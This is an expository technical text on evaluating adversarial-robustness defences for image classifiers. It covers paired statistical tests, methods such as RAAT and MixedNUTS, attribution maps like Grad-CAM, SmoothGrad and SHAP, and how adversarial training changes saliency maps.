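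To separate the effect of a defence from the effect of synthetic pictures, an evaluator needs four networks: undefended and defended, each trained with and without the synthetic pictures. Training length is harder to match. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. An evaluator therefore has to choose between giving the defended and undefended networks the same number of steps and giving them the same amount of computation. Either comparison can be useful, but the evaluator should say which it is.

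A defence's settings also affect how much it lowers clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with TRADES and varied the weight on its robustness penalty. Raising the weight from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, and adversarial accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%. Testing only the higher weight would have overstated how much clean accuracy the defence has to lose.

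### Inputs gained and lost

The difference between two accuracies does not show how many predictions changed. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 unaltered test pictures, RobustBench's undefended model gets 522 wrong and Mądry and colleagues' defended network gets 1,286 wrong. The defended network might get the same 522 wrong plus another 764, or it might get all 522 right and get wrong 1,286 that the undefended model got right.

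A two-by-two table separates these cases. Here is an invented example for 10,000 unaltered pictures:

| | Defended model right | Defended model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended model right** | 9,200 | 300 |
| **Undefended model wrong** | 240 | 260 |

Clean accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.4%. The defence makes the classifier wrong on 300 pictures it had classified correctly and right on 240 it had misclassified, so the net loss of 60 correct predictions comes from 540 changes.

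An evaluator also needs to know whether a difference this small could be chance. If a test set of n pictures is a random sample, the standard error of an accuracy p is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 pictures and 1.6 points for 1,000. Many ImageNet evaluations use 1,000 pictures because attacks are slow. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for example, a defended ImageNet model classified 731 of 1,000 unaltered pictures correctly, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points.

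Treating the two accuracies in the invented example as independent gives a standard error of 0.32 points for their difference. The 0.6-point fall is then 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But both models saw the same pictures, so a paired test is more suitable. McNemar's test ignores the pictures on which the models agree and asks whether the losses and gains could be equally likely:

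$$z = \frac{300-240}{\sqrt{300+240}} \approx 2.6$$

If losses and gains were equally likely, a difference at least this large would occur about 1% of the time. With a tenth as many pictures and the same proportions, z would be only 0.8, too small to distinguish the fall from chance.

The same table can be built from results under attack, with each model attacked separately. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) call the losses "robustness negative flips", meaning inputs for which an attack finds an adversarial example against the new model but not against the old one. If the old model is undefended and has 0% adversarial accuracy, no such flips can occur. They matter when one defence replaces another. If adversarial accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, the new model still fails on 35% of all inputs, and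 the old model might have been robust on all of them. The new model would then have lost about 58% (35/60) of the inputs on which the old one was robust.

Angioni and colleagues found that when they replaced image classifiers with more robust ones, the new models were fooled on some inputs where the old ones had resisted the attack. They propose a training method that penalises the new model for moving away from the old model's outputs on inputs where the old model resisted the attack. Some apparent losses may come from the evaluation, however, because the old model looks robust on an input if the attack fails to find an adversarial example that exists.

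### Variation between training runs

Neither the standard error nor McNemar's test accounts for the randomness of training. Two networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights will have slightly different accuracies. The thesis *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports standard deviations over three training runs. For a WideResNet trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, they were 0.18 points for clean accuracy and 0.23 points for accuracy under AutoAttack. For a larger network trained on CIFAR-100 with the thesis's own method, they were 0.24 and 0.15 points.

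That method beat TRADES on CIFAR-100 by 2.54 points of clean accuracy and 1.12 points of adversarial accuracy. Both leads are several times the variation between runs. A lead of 0.2 points from one run of each method would be weak evidence that one is better, even on a very large test set.

### Classes and unfamiliar attacks

An average can also hide large differences between classes. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class, so a net loss of 764 pictures could lower accuracy by about 7.6 points in every class, or by about 76 points in one class and not at all in the others. The difference matters to someone who mostly needs to recognise cats. An evaluator can make a separate two-by-two table for each class, but the standard errors will be about three times as large as for the whole test set. With ten classes, one or two may also appear to change by chance.

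Talluri reports an average drop of 23.5 points from ℓ∞ attacks to the worst norm, which suggests that gains under one threat model may not carry over to another. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change a single colour value by about 127 of 255 steps, while a model trained at ℓ∞ 8/255 was trained on changes of at most 8 steps.

Attacks without a norm limit can differ even more. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested models against six kinds of black-box attack, including random changes, geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. Adversarial training helped a group of ResNet-50 networks cope with changes in structure but not in colour. The full paper, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), cites earlier work in which shifting hue and saturation without changing brightness lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of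 convolutional networks to below 10%.

Across the models in the study, ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average, and ten times as many weights lowered it by about 13.4%. Model size and the amount of training data can therefore affect comparisons under these attacks too.

### Attempts to reduce the cost

Some researchers change adversarial training to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training pictures that an attack could turn into errors with only a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on these pictures hardly changed the network's robustness, and at a suitable strength it improved clean accuracy. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses smaller changes for such pictures. It also blends two attacked versions of each picture and trains the network so that its prediction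 for the blend mixes its predictions for the unattacked versions in the same proportions.

These are the averages over three training runs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the reported variation between runs:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.92% ± 0.23 | 46.74% ± 0.37 |
| Cons-AT, an earlier method | 83.42% ± 0.21 | 47.72% ± 0.22 |
| RAAT | 83.69% ± 0.27 | 47.94% ± 0.25 |

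RAAT fairly clearly outperforms standard adversarial training, by 0.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.2 points in accuracy under attack. It leads Cons-AT by 0.2 to 0.3 points on each measure, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

Wang and colleagues also rank methods by the average of clean and adversarial accuracy, which can be misleading. In their CIFAR-100 comparison of small networks, two of the older defences score 31.6 and 35.9. Bunzel reports 72.92% clean accuracy for an undefended network of the same type, which would score 36.5 and rank above both defences even if its adversarial accuracy were 0%. The harmonic mean, which Wang and colleagues also report, avoids this problem because it is zero when either accuracy is zero.

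MixedNUTS takes a different approach and combines two networks that have already been through training, one undefended and one defended. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, start from the observation that defended networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The method mixes the two networks' probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{undefended}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{defended}}$$

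Before mixing, the undefended network's top class gets a probability of 1 and every other class gets 0. The defended network's weight, α, is at least one half. The defended network determines the answer whenever its top class leads every other class by more than (1 − α)/α.

Suppose α is 0.6, so the lead has to exceed 0.67. On an unaltered picture of a cat, the defended network wrongly gives "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.4, while the undefended one answers "cat". The mixture gives "cat" 0.64 and "dog" 0.30, which corrects the mistake. Now suppose an attacker makes the undefended network classify a picture of a dog as a car, but the defended network still gives "dog" 0.85 and "car" 0.05. The mixture is still right, with 0.51 for "dog" and 0.43 for "car". If the attack had also lowered the defended network's lead to 0.3, the mixture would have answered "car".

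MixedNUTS therefore adjusts the defended network's logits to make its confident predictions more confident and its uncertain predictions less confident. The adjustment has three parameters and almost never changes the network's predicted class. A search over 512 combinations sets the parameters, which then determine α.

On CIFAR-10, the defended network was Peng's, which has 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% adversarial accuracy. MixedNUTS has 95.19% and 69.71%, so it gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.4 points of adversarial accuracy. The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises by 7.86 points and adversarial accuracy falls by 0.87. On ImageNet, clean error falls by 12% of its previous value and adversarial error rises by 2.6%. The adversarial figures come from versions of AutoAttack that Bai and colleagues adapted to the mixture.

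Part of the improvement may come from the undefended network's size and extra training data. Bai and colleagues checked the effect of size by training a single TRADES network as large as the mixture, and it did no better than the original, smaller one. But they did not retune the training for the larger network and compared the two on only 1,000 images, so the result does not rule out an effect of size.

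Wu and colleagues' best transformer, a single network, has since outperformed MixedNUTS on both measures on CIFAR-10, but it needed 10,000 epochs of adversarial training. MixedNUTS needs no new training. Setting it up for CIFAR-100 took about an hour on one graphics processor to attack 1,000 pictures, plus a few seconds on a laptop to choose the parameters. However, MixedNUTS must run both of its networks on every picture, which adds at least 25% to the computation.

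## What do explanation methods compute?

Accuracy measures how often a classifier is right, but not which parts of a picture its answers depend on. Researchers study this dependence with attribution maps, which score each pixel or region by how much it mattered to one class. Each method defines "mattered" differently.

| Method | What the scores measure | What it needs from the model | Main choices |
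|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Effect of a tiny change to each pixel | Gradients | Signed or absolute values |
| Gradient times input | Each pixel's contribution, as if the model were linear | Gradients | Zero as the reference value |
| Integrated gradients | Each pixel's share of the difference in score between a baseline picture and this one | Gradients | Baseline, number of steps |
| SmoothGrad | Average effect of a tiny change over many noisy copies | Gradients | Noise level, number of copies |
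| Grad-CAM | How strongly each region supports the class | Gradients and signals inside a convolutional network | Layer |
| LIME | Effect of hiding each region, estimated with a simple model | Outputs only | Regions, fill colour, sampling, weighting |
| SHAP | Average effect of revealing each feature, over all possible orders | Outputs only | Replacement values, sampling |

### Gradients and contributions

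Let S_c(x) be the logit of class c for picture x. The simplest map is its input gradient:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

FGSM uses only the signs of the loss gradient, whereas many saliency maps show only the absolute values of the logit gradient. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that absolute values give clearer maps for ImageNet photographs, possibly because a white ball on a dark background has a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background has a negative one, although both are evidence for "ball". The paper also caps the highest scores, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest of the map look black.

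Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value:

$$\phi_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, the attribution is the weight times the input value, which is exactly what that value adds to the score. The method treats zero as the absence of a feature. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background gets no attribution, even if the classifier recognised it.

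### Attributions for the linear classifier

In the worked example, a typical input of class +1 has a strong feature of 1 and four weak features of 0.1, and the attacker lowers each by 0.2. Gradient times input gives these contributions:

| Model and input | Strong feature | Four weak features | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Undefended, attacked | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
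| Defended, clean | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Defended, attacked | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

These contributions match the rise in adversarial accuracy from 0% to 95%. The attack works mainly through the weak features, which the defended model ignores. Clean accuracy falls because those features also corrected the undefended model's mistakes on reversed inputs.

Even here, the two clean maps alone would not reveal the weakness. Suppose the weak features had a value of 1 and a weight of 0.3, instead of a value of 0.1 and a weight of 3. They would still contribute 1.2, but the same attack would lower the score only from 2.2 to 1.76. Gradient times input shows how much each feature contributes to the score, but how far an attacker can lower the score depends on the weights and the budget.

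A deep network offers no such exact reading. Its gradient changes from point to point, so the attacked picture has different "weights" from the clean one, and the contributions generally do not add up to the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give an example with one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$$

As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, so the feature causes nearly the whole output at x = 1. But gradient times input gives it a score of only 0.034 there, because the curve is almost flat.

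### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline picture x′ to the actual picture:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to S_c(x) − S_c(x′), a property called completeness. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives the full 0.993. Software approximates the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 steps, and the evaluator can check the approximation by adding up the scores and comparing the total with S_c(x) − S_c(x′).

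The usual baseline for pictures is a black image, but the choice of baseline can change the scores. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets a score of 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both sets of scores are correct because they compare the input with different baselines.

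To study an attack, the evaluator can use the clean picture as the baseline and the attacked one as the input. The scores then add up to the change in the logit that the attack caused. For the undefended linear model, this gives −0.2 for the strong feature and −2.4 for the weak ones. In a deep network, the scores still add up to the change in the logit, apart from numerical error, but each pixel's share depends on the path from one picture to the other.

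### SmoothGrad

A network's gradient can fluctuate sharply between pictures that look identical, which may be why gradient maps often look noisy. SmoothGrad averages the maps of n copies of the picture, each with different Gaussian noise:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\eta_k), \qquad \eta_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well, and that maps changed little beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, since they had no correct map to compare them with.

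Sarpong and Commey point out that a signed SmoothGrad map estimates the gradient of a different model, one that averages the network's score over the same noise. If absolute values are taken before averaging, the map no longer estimates that gradient. The noise is also large compared with a typical attack. Noise of 10% is about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, roughly three times an attack budget of 8/255. SmoothGrad may therefore average out the local gradient fluctuations that affect an attack.

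### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network computes many feature maps, grids of signals that each respond to some pattern at different places in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the feature maps A¹, A² and so on from the last convolutional layer. The method first averages the gradient of the class's logit over all Z positions in each map, then uses the averages as weights:

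$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a layer has two feature maps, each with two positions. The first map has signals (2, 0) and a weight of 0.5, and the second has signals (0, 3) and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum is (1, −0.6), and the ReLU turns it into (1, 0), so only the first position counts as support for the class.

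Grad-CAM needs no baseline, but its maps are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues studied, the last convolutional layer had 14×14 positions, so the method produced a 14×14 map that was then enlarged to the size of the picture. Such a map can show that a network responded to a cat, but not which pixels of the cat an attacker exploited.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME treats the classifier as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the following steps for a picture:

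1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
3. Record the classifier's probability for the chosen class on each copy.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Choose a small number of superpixels, such as ten, and fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which of them are visible.

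The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different maps. The method also assumes that hiding regions reveals what matters to the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues give the counterexample of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a behaviour that no selection of superpixels can explain.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a reward between players. Here the players are features and the reward is the model's output. If v(S) is the output when only the features in set S are known, feature i out of d features gets

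$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big)$$

The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when i is added to the features before it, taken over every possible order. Suppose a classifier gives "pig" a probability of 0.1 when the whole picture is hidden, 0.5 when only the head is visible, 0.3 when only the body is visible and 0.9 when both are. Revealing the head adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The body's is 0.3 by the same calculation. The two values add up to 0.8, which is the total rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

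Twenty regions already give more than a million sets, so software samples them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that a regression like LIME's gives the exact Shapley values if it uses a particular weighting and includes every set.

SHAP also needs a rule for hidden features. A common choice replaces them with values from other inputs, as if features were independent. For a linear model this gives

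$$\phi_i = w_i\big(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i]\big)$$

In the worked example, if both classes are equally common, every feature averages zero and SHAP agrees with gradient times input. If 90% of inputs belong to class +1, each weak feature averages 0.08, and the four together contribute only 0.24 instead of 1.2. The model and the input are the same, but SHAP now compares each weak feature with an average that is already close to its typical value for class +1.

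On an attacked picture, LIME and SHAP also cannot separate an object's effect on the output from the effect of the attacker's changes to it, because hiding a region removes both.

### Four maps for each picture

A before-and-after comparison needs at least four maps per picture, all from the same method:

1. the undefended model on the clean picture
2. the undefended model on the picture as attacked against that model
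3. the defended model on the clean picture
4. the defended model on the picture as attacked against the defended model

Comparing the two clean maps shows what the defence changes when there is no attack. Comparing one model's clean and attacked maps shows what the attack changes. The two attacked maps are harder to compare because both the models and the pictures differ. A fifth map, computed for the defended model on the picture made to attack the undefended model, helps to separate these effects.

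The evaluator must also decide which class each map explains. If each map explains the predicted class, an attack that changes the prediction from "pig" to "airliner" also changes the class being explained, and the maps can differ for that reason alone. Explaining the true class in every map avoids this problem, but the maps may not show what caused the error.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photo of a dog and a cat until a network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of the correct dog breed fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still highlighted the two animals. The researchers took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. But those maps are for classes to which the network gave almost no probability, and they do not show which parts of the image led it to predict "airliner".

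One solution is to explain the margin between the logits of the true class and the wrong class. Its gradient is the difference between the two classes' signed gradient maps. If the defended model still classifies a picture correctly, the evaluator can use the wrong class that the undefended model chose.

It is usually better to explain a classifier's logits than its probabilities, because the gradients of probabilities can round to zero, as they did for the ballot-paper network. But larger logits make gradient maps stronger, so the evaluator should rescale maps before comparing their strength across models.

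*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares naturally and adversarially trained networks by explaining the logit of the predicted class on 1,000 random test pictures that every network classifies correctly. All the maps of a clean picture therefore explain the same class. For attacked pictures, this selection rule would leave nothing to compare if the attack reduces the undefended model's accuracy to 0%. The evaluator can instead report separate results for pictures on which the defended model withstands the attack and those on which it fails.

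Baselines, noise levels and superpixels should stay the same across all maps. If a method uses random sampling, the evaluator can also run it twice on the same model and picture. A difference between two models' maps means little if it is no larger than the difference between those two runs.

### Measures for comparing maps

**Rank correlation** shows whether two maps put pixels in the same order of importance. If d_i is the difference between pixel i's ranks in the two maps, and there are n pixels and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

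$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If four regions rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in one map and 2, 1, 3, 4 in another, ρ is 0.8. Some researchers rank absolute values instead, so that strong evidence against a class also ranks high. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports an absolute rank correlation between maps made before and after randomising a network's weights.

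Rank correlation can miss the change that causes an error. In the linear example, the attack on the undefended model lowers the strong feature's contribution from 1.0 to 0.8 and each weak feature's contribution from 0.3 to −0.3. The strong feature still ranks first and the weak ones still tie, so the rank correlation is 1 even though the prediction has reversed.

**Overlap with an annotated region** compares a map with the part of the picture that shows the object. The evaluator keeps the highest-scoring pixels, such as the top 15%, and calculates intersection over union (IoU):

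$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both the map and the region}}{\text{pixels in either}}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) depends on how many of the highest-scoring pixels the evaluator keeps. If the object covers 40% of the picture and the evaluator keeps the top 15% of pixels, the IoU is only 37.5% even when all of them lie on the object. A simpler measure, the pointing game, checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Both measure agreement with a person's idea of what should matter, so a correct map will score badly if the classifier relies on the background.

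**Sparsity** measures how concentrated a map is. The Gini index, which Bhusal and colleagues use, sorts the absolute scores from smallest, a_(1), to largest, a_(n):

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,a_{(i)}}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{(i)}}$$

The sparsity index is 0 when all pixels have the same score and close to 1 when only one pixel out of many has a nonzero score. For the clean contributions in the linear example, the index is 0.25 for the undefended model and 0.80 for the defended one. A sparse map can still highlight the wrong pixels, because the index does not depend on where the scores are.

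*RISE* (2018) introduced the **deletion and insertion tests**, which check a map against the model's behaviour. In the deletion test, the evaluator removes pixels from the most to the least important and plots the class's probability. If the probability falls quickly, the area under the curve is small, which suggests that the map identified pixels the model relied on. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and a large area is better.

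Removing a pixel means replacing it with something, and the choice of replacement affects the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The deletion test ranked the methods differently depending on whether the replacement was noise, a single colour, a local average or a filtered version of the picture.

Comparing two models in this way is even harder. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) criticises existing tests for using pictures unlike those the model was trained on and for not allowing comparisons between models. The linear example illustrates the second problem. Suppose an evaluator sets features to zero one at a time, in order of contribution, and plots the score as a share of its starting value. The area under the curve is 0.37 for the undefended model and 0.10 for the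 defended one. Both maps are exactly right, but the defended model's map looks much better because that model uses only one feature, while the undefended model uses five. A fairer test compares each map's deletion order with a random order on the same model.

### A study without a defended model

Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, illustrate how these comparisons work and what they can miss. They used an undefended ImageNet classifier, EfficientNetV2B0, and 189 pictures. A segmentation model outlined the object in each picture, and the researchers kept only pictures with clear outlines. They compared the outlines with the top 15% of pixels from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME maps.

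The attacks were FGSM and its iterated form, the basic iterative method (BIM), which is similar to PGD without a random start. Both had a budget of 2.5% of the pixel range, or about 6/255, and BIM took ten steps. The last three columns give the average IoU.

| Attack | Accuracy | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.94% | 19.83% | 34.66% | 24.78% |
| FGSM | 58.73% | 19.63% | 33.67% | 24.57% |
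| BIM | 45.50% | 19.46% | 32.75% | 24.63% |

Accuracy nearly halved under BIM, while the largest change in IoU was 1.9 points. Nur and Sadat also measured the root mean square error (RMSE) between each map and the outline, and it rose by at most 1.1 points. They conclude that IoU and RMSE may not be sensitive enough to detect the attacks.

The changes may be small partly because the averages include pictures that the model still classified correctly. BIM reduced the number of correct predictions by 84, and if only those pictures' maps had changed, their average Grad-CAM IoU would have fallen by about 4.3 points. Another possible reason is that the maps seem to explain whichever class the model predicted. The pictures show animals, so an attack that changes the prediction from one bird species to another could leave the map on the same bird.

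IoU and RMSE rank the methods differently even without an attack. Grad-CAM has the best IoU and SmoothGrad the worst, but SmoothGrad has the lowest RMSE. A map can get a low RMSE by highlighting very little. If an object covers 10% of a picture, an empty map has an RMSE of 31.6% against a black-and-white mask of the object, which is lower than any RMSE in the study.

The attack was probably weak. Iterated attacks usually reduce an undefended model's accuracy to about 0% at such a budget, but this attack left it at 45.50%. A stronger attack might have changed the maps more.

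Nur and Sadat tested no defended model and suggest defences for future work, so their study provides only the first two of the four maps. It cannot show whether a defence would make the maps more stable, move them towards the object or leave them unchanged. It also cannot show whether maps change less when a model keeps more of its accuracy under attack.

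## How do explanations of a classifier change after a defence?

In the linear worked example, the defence changes the input gradient from (1, 3, 3, 3, 3) to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The new gradient has only one nonzero entry and points in nearly the same direction as a typical input. Adversarially trained image classifiers show weaker forms of both changes, and their gradient maps are often easier for people to read.

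### Gradients that follow the object

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared undefended and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, such as "dog" and "bird". They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each input pixel, only clipping extreme values and rescaling. The undefended networks' gradients looked like noise, while the defended networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features. Adversarial training had this effect even with a small perturbation budget, such as the ℓ∞ budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255) used for ImageNet.

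They then attacked the networks with far larger budgets than in training, up to 0.25 on ImageNet. The attacked pictures looked like noisy copies of the originals for undefended networks, but often looked like members of another class for defended ones. Tsipras and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes that people also ignore, so it has to rely more on features that people can see. Researchers now say that such networks have perceptually aligned gradients.

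The same change appeared in linear classifiers that Tsipras and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The undefended classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the defended one ignored them. Tsipras and colleagues' evidence for deep networks consists of example pictures, and they call the experiments exploratory.

### Measuring the alignment

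Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how closely a gradient resembles the picture. They started from a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x. To change the prediction, an attacker must shift the score by |w·x|. A change of ℓ2 size ‖δ‖ shifts the score by at most ‖δ‖‖w‖, when it points along w. The smallest successful change is therefore

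$$r(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the picture and the gradient. If the size of the picture is fixed, the only way to move it further from the boundary is to make the gradient look more like the picture or its negative. For a deep network, Etmann and colleagues replace w with the gradient of the predicted class's logit, S, and call the result the alignment:

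$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x\cdot\nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|_2}$$

In the worked example, an ordinary input has an alignment of 0.36 with the undefended model's gradient and 1.00 with the defended model's. The angle falls from 69° to 11°.

Alignment equals distance only if the classifier has no constant term. With a score of w·x + b, the distance becomes |w·x + b|/‖w‖, but the alignment is still |w·x|/‖w‖. Deep networks contain many such constants, so the link between alignment and distance had to be tested by experiment.

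Etmann and colleagues made networks more robust by penalising the squared size of the loss gradient, without using adversarial training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned an ImageNet network at seven penalty strengths, then attacked 1,000 pictures per model. The median alignment rose with the median distance to an adversarial example on both datasets, but eventually levelled off on MNIST.

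Within a single ImageNet model, alignment and distance had no visible correlation across individual pictures, although they were closely correlated on MNIST. A clear map of one photograph is therefore poor evidence that the photograph is hard to attack. On ImageNet, x·∇S was also negative about as often as it was positive, so the gradient resembled a negative of the photograph about as often as the photograph itself. The alignment score ignores the sign because it uses the absolute value. The score also depends on the pixel encoding, so rescaling pixels from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] can change it.

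### Shape and texture

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) found that adversarial training shifts this reliance towards shape. The defended networks' SmoothGrad scores were concentrated on the outlines of objects, while the undefended networks' were more scattered.

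To measure the shift, they used style transfer, which changes a photograph's textures but keeps its outlines. They also cut short the training of an undefended network so that its accuracy on clean images was as low as that of some defended networks. The table shows results on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images. The last column is the share of initially correct predictions that stayed correct after style transfer.

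| Training | Clean | Under PGD | Repainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.02% | 0.01% | 7.25% |
| Undefended, stopped early | 60.35% | 0.01% | 7.16% |
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 69.42% | 0.18% | 18.31% |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 61.85% | 6.87% | 20.51% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 54.42% | 14.25% | 18.81% |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 66.21% | 0.01% | 15.07% |

The network whose training was stopped early was no more accurate on repainted pictures than the fully trained one, so low clean accuracy does not explain the shift. Zhang and Zhu suggest that reliance on shape partly explains why adversarially trained networks are robust. However, a network can rely more on shape without becoming robust, since the FGSM-trained network was twice as accurate as the undefended one on repainted pictures but no more accurate under PGD. The shift was smaller on Caltech-256, which has larger photographs. Accuracy on repainted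 pictures there was 16.83% for the undefended network and between 19.75% and 22.53% for the defended ones.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adding colour distortion, noise and blur to the training pictures also substantially reduces reliance on texture. This shift does not mean that a network has learned to detect shapes as such. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) examined the hidden units of robust networks and found that they favour neither shape nor texture strongly, and that most are generalists that detect low-level features.

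### Sparser maps

Adversarial training should concentrate a linear classifier's gradient on fewer features, because the worst-case margin, y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, subtracts ε for every unit of weight. In the worked example, each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.1 to the clean margin but lets an attacker with ε = 0.2 remove 0.2. Training against this attacker therefore pushes the weak features' weights to zero. The strong feature keeps its weight because each unit adds 1 on ordinary inputs, which is more than the attacker can remove.

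Developers can also add a penalty on ‖w‖₁ to ordinary training. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) hypothesized that ℓ∞ adversarial training gives much sparser attributions than this penalty at similar accuracy. It used the Gini index to measure the sparsity of attributions from integrated gradients and a version of SHAP.

Bhusal and colleagues used the same index in 2026 on networks for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

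| Map | Data | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Input gradient | CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Input gradient | ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | Fashion-MNIST | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | ImageNette | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Independent random values from a bell curve have a Gini index of about 0.41, so the undefended CIFAR-10 gradient is only slightly more concentrated than noise, while the defended one is clearly more concentrated. The high values for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST come partly from the images' black backgrounds, which always score zero with a black baseline.

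The change on ImageNette is small, but the gain in robustness was also small. Adversarial training there used a budget of only 1/255 and raised accuracy under PGD from 1.6% to 12.2%, compared with a rise from 4.8% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10.

### Why ℓ∞ attacks favour sparse gradients

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from linear classifiers to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The analysis covers two classes, labelled 0 and 1.

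Suppose the network's output f(x) lies between 0 and 1 and the loss is |f(x) − y|. For an input with label 0, the clean loss is f(x), and the loss under attack is the highest value f takes within the budget. The loss under attack is therefore the clean loss plus the largest rise in f that the attacker can cause. For an input with label 1, it is the clean loss plus the largest fall. Adversarial training with this loss minimises the clean loss plus a penalty for how far an attacker can move the output away from the label.

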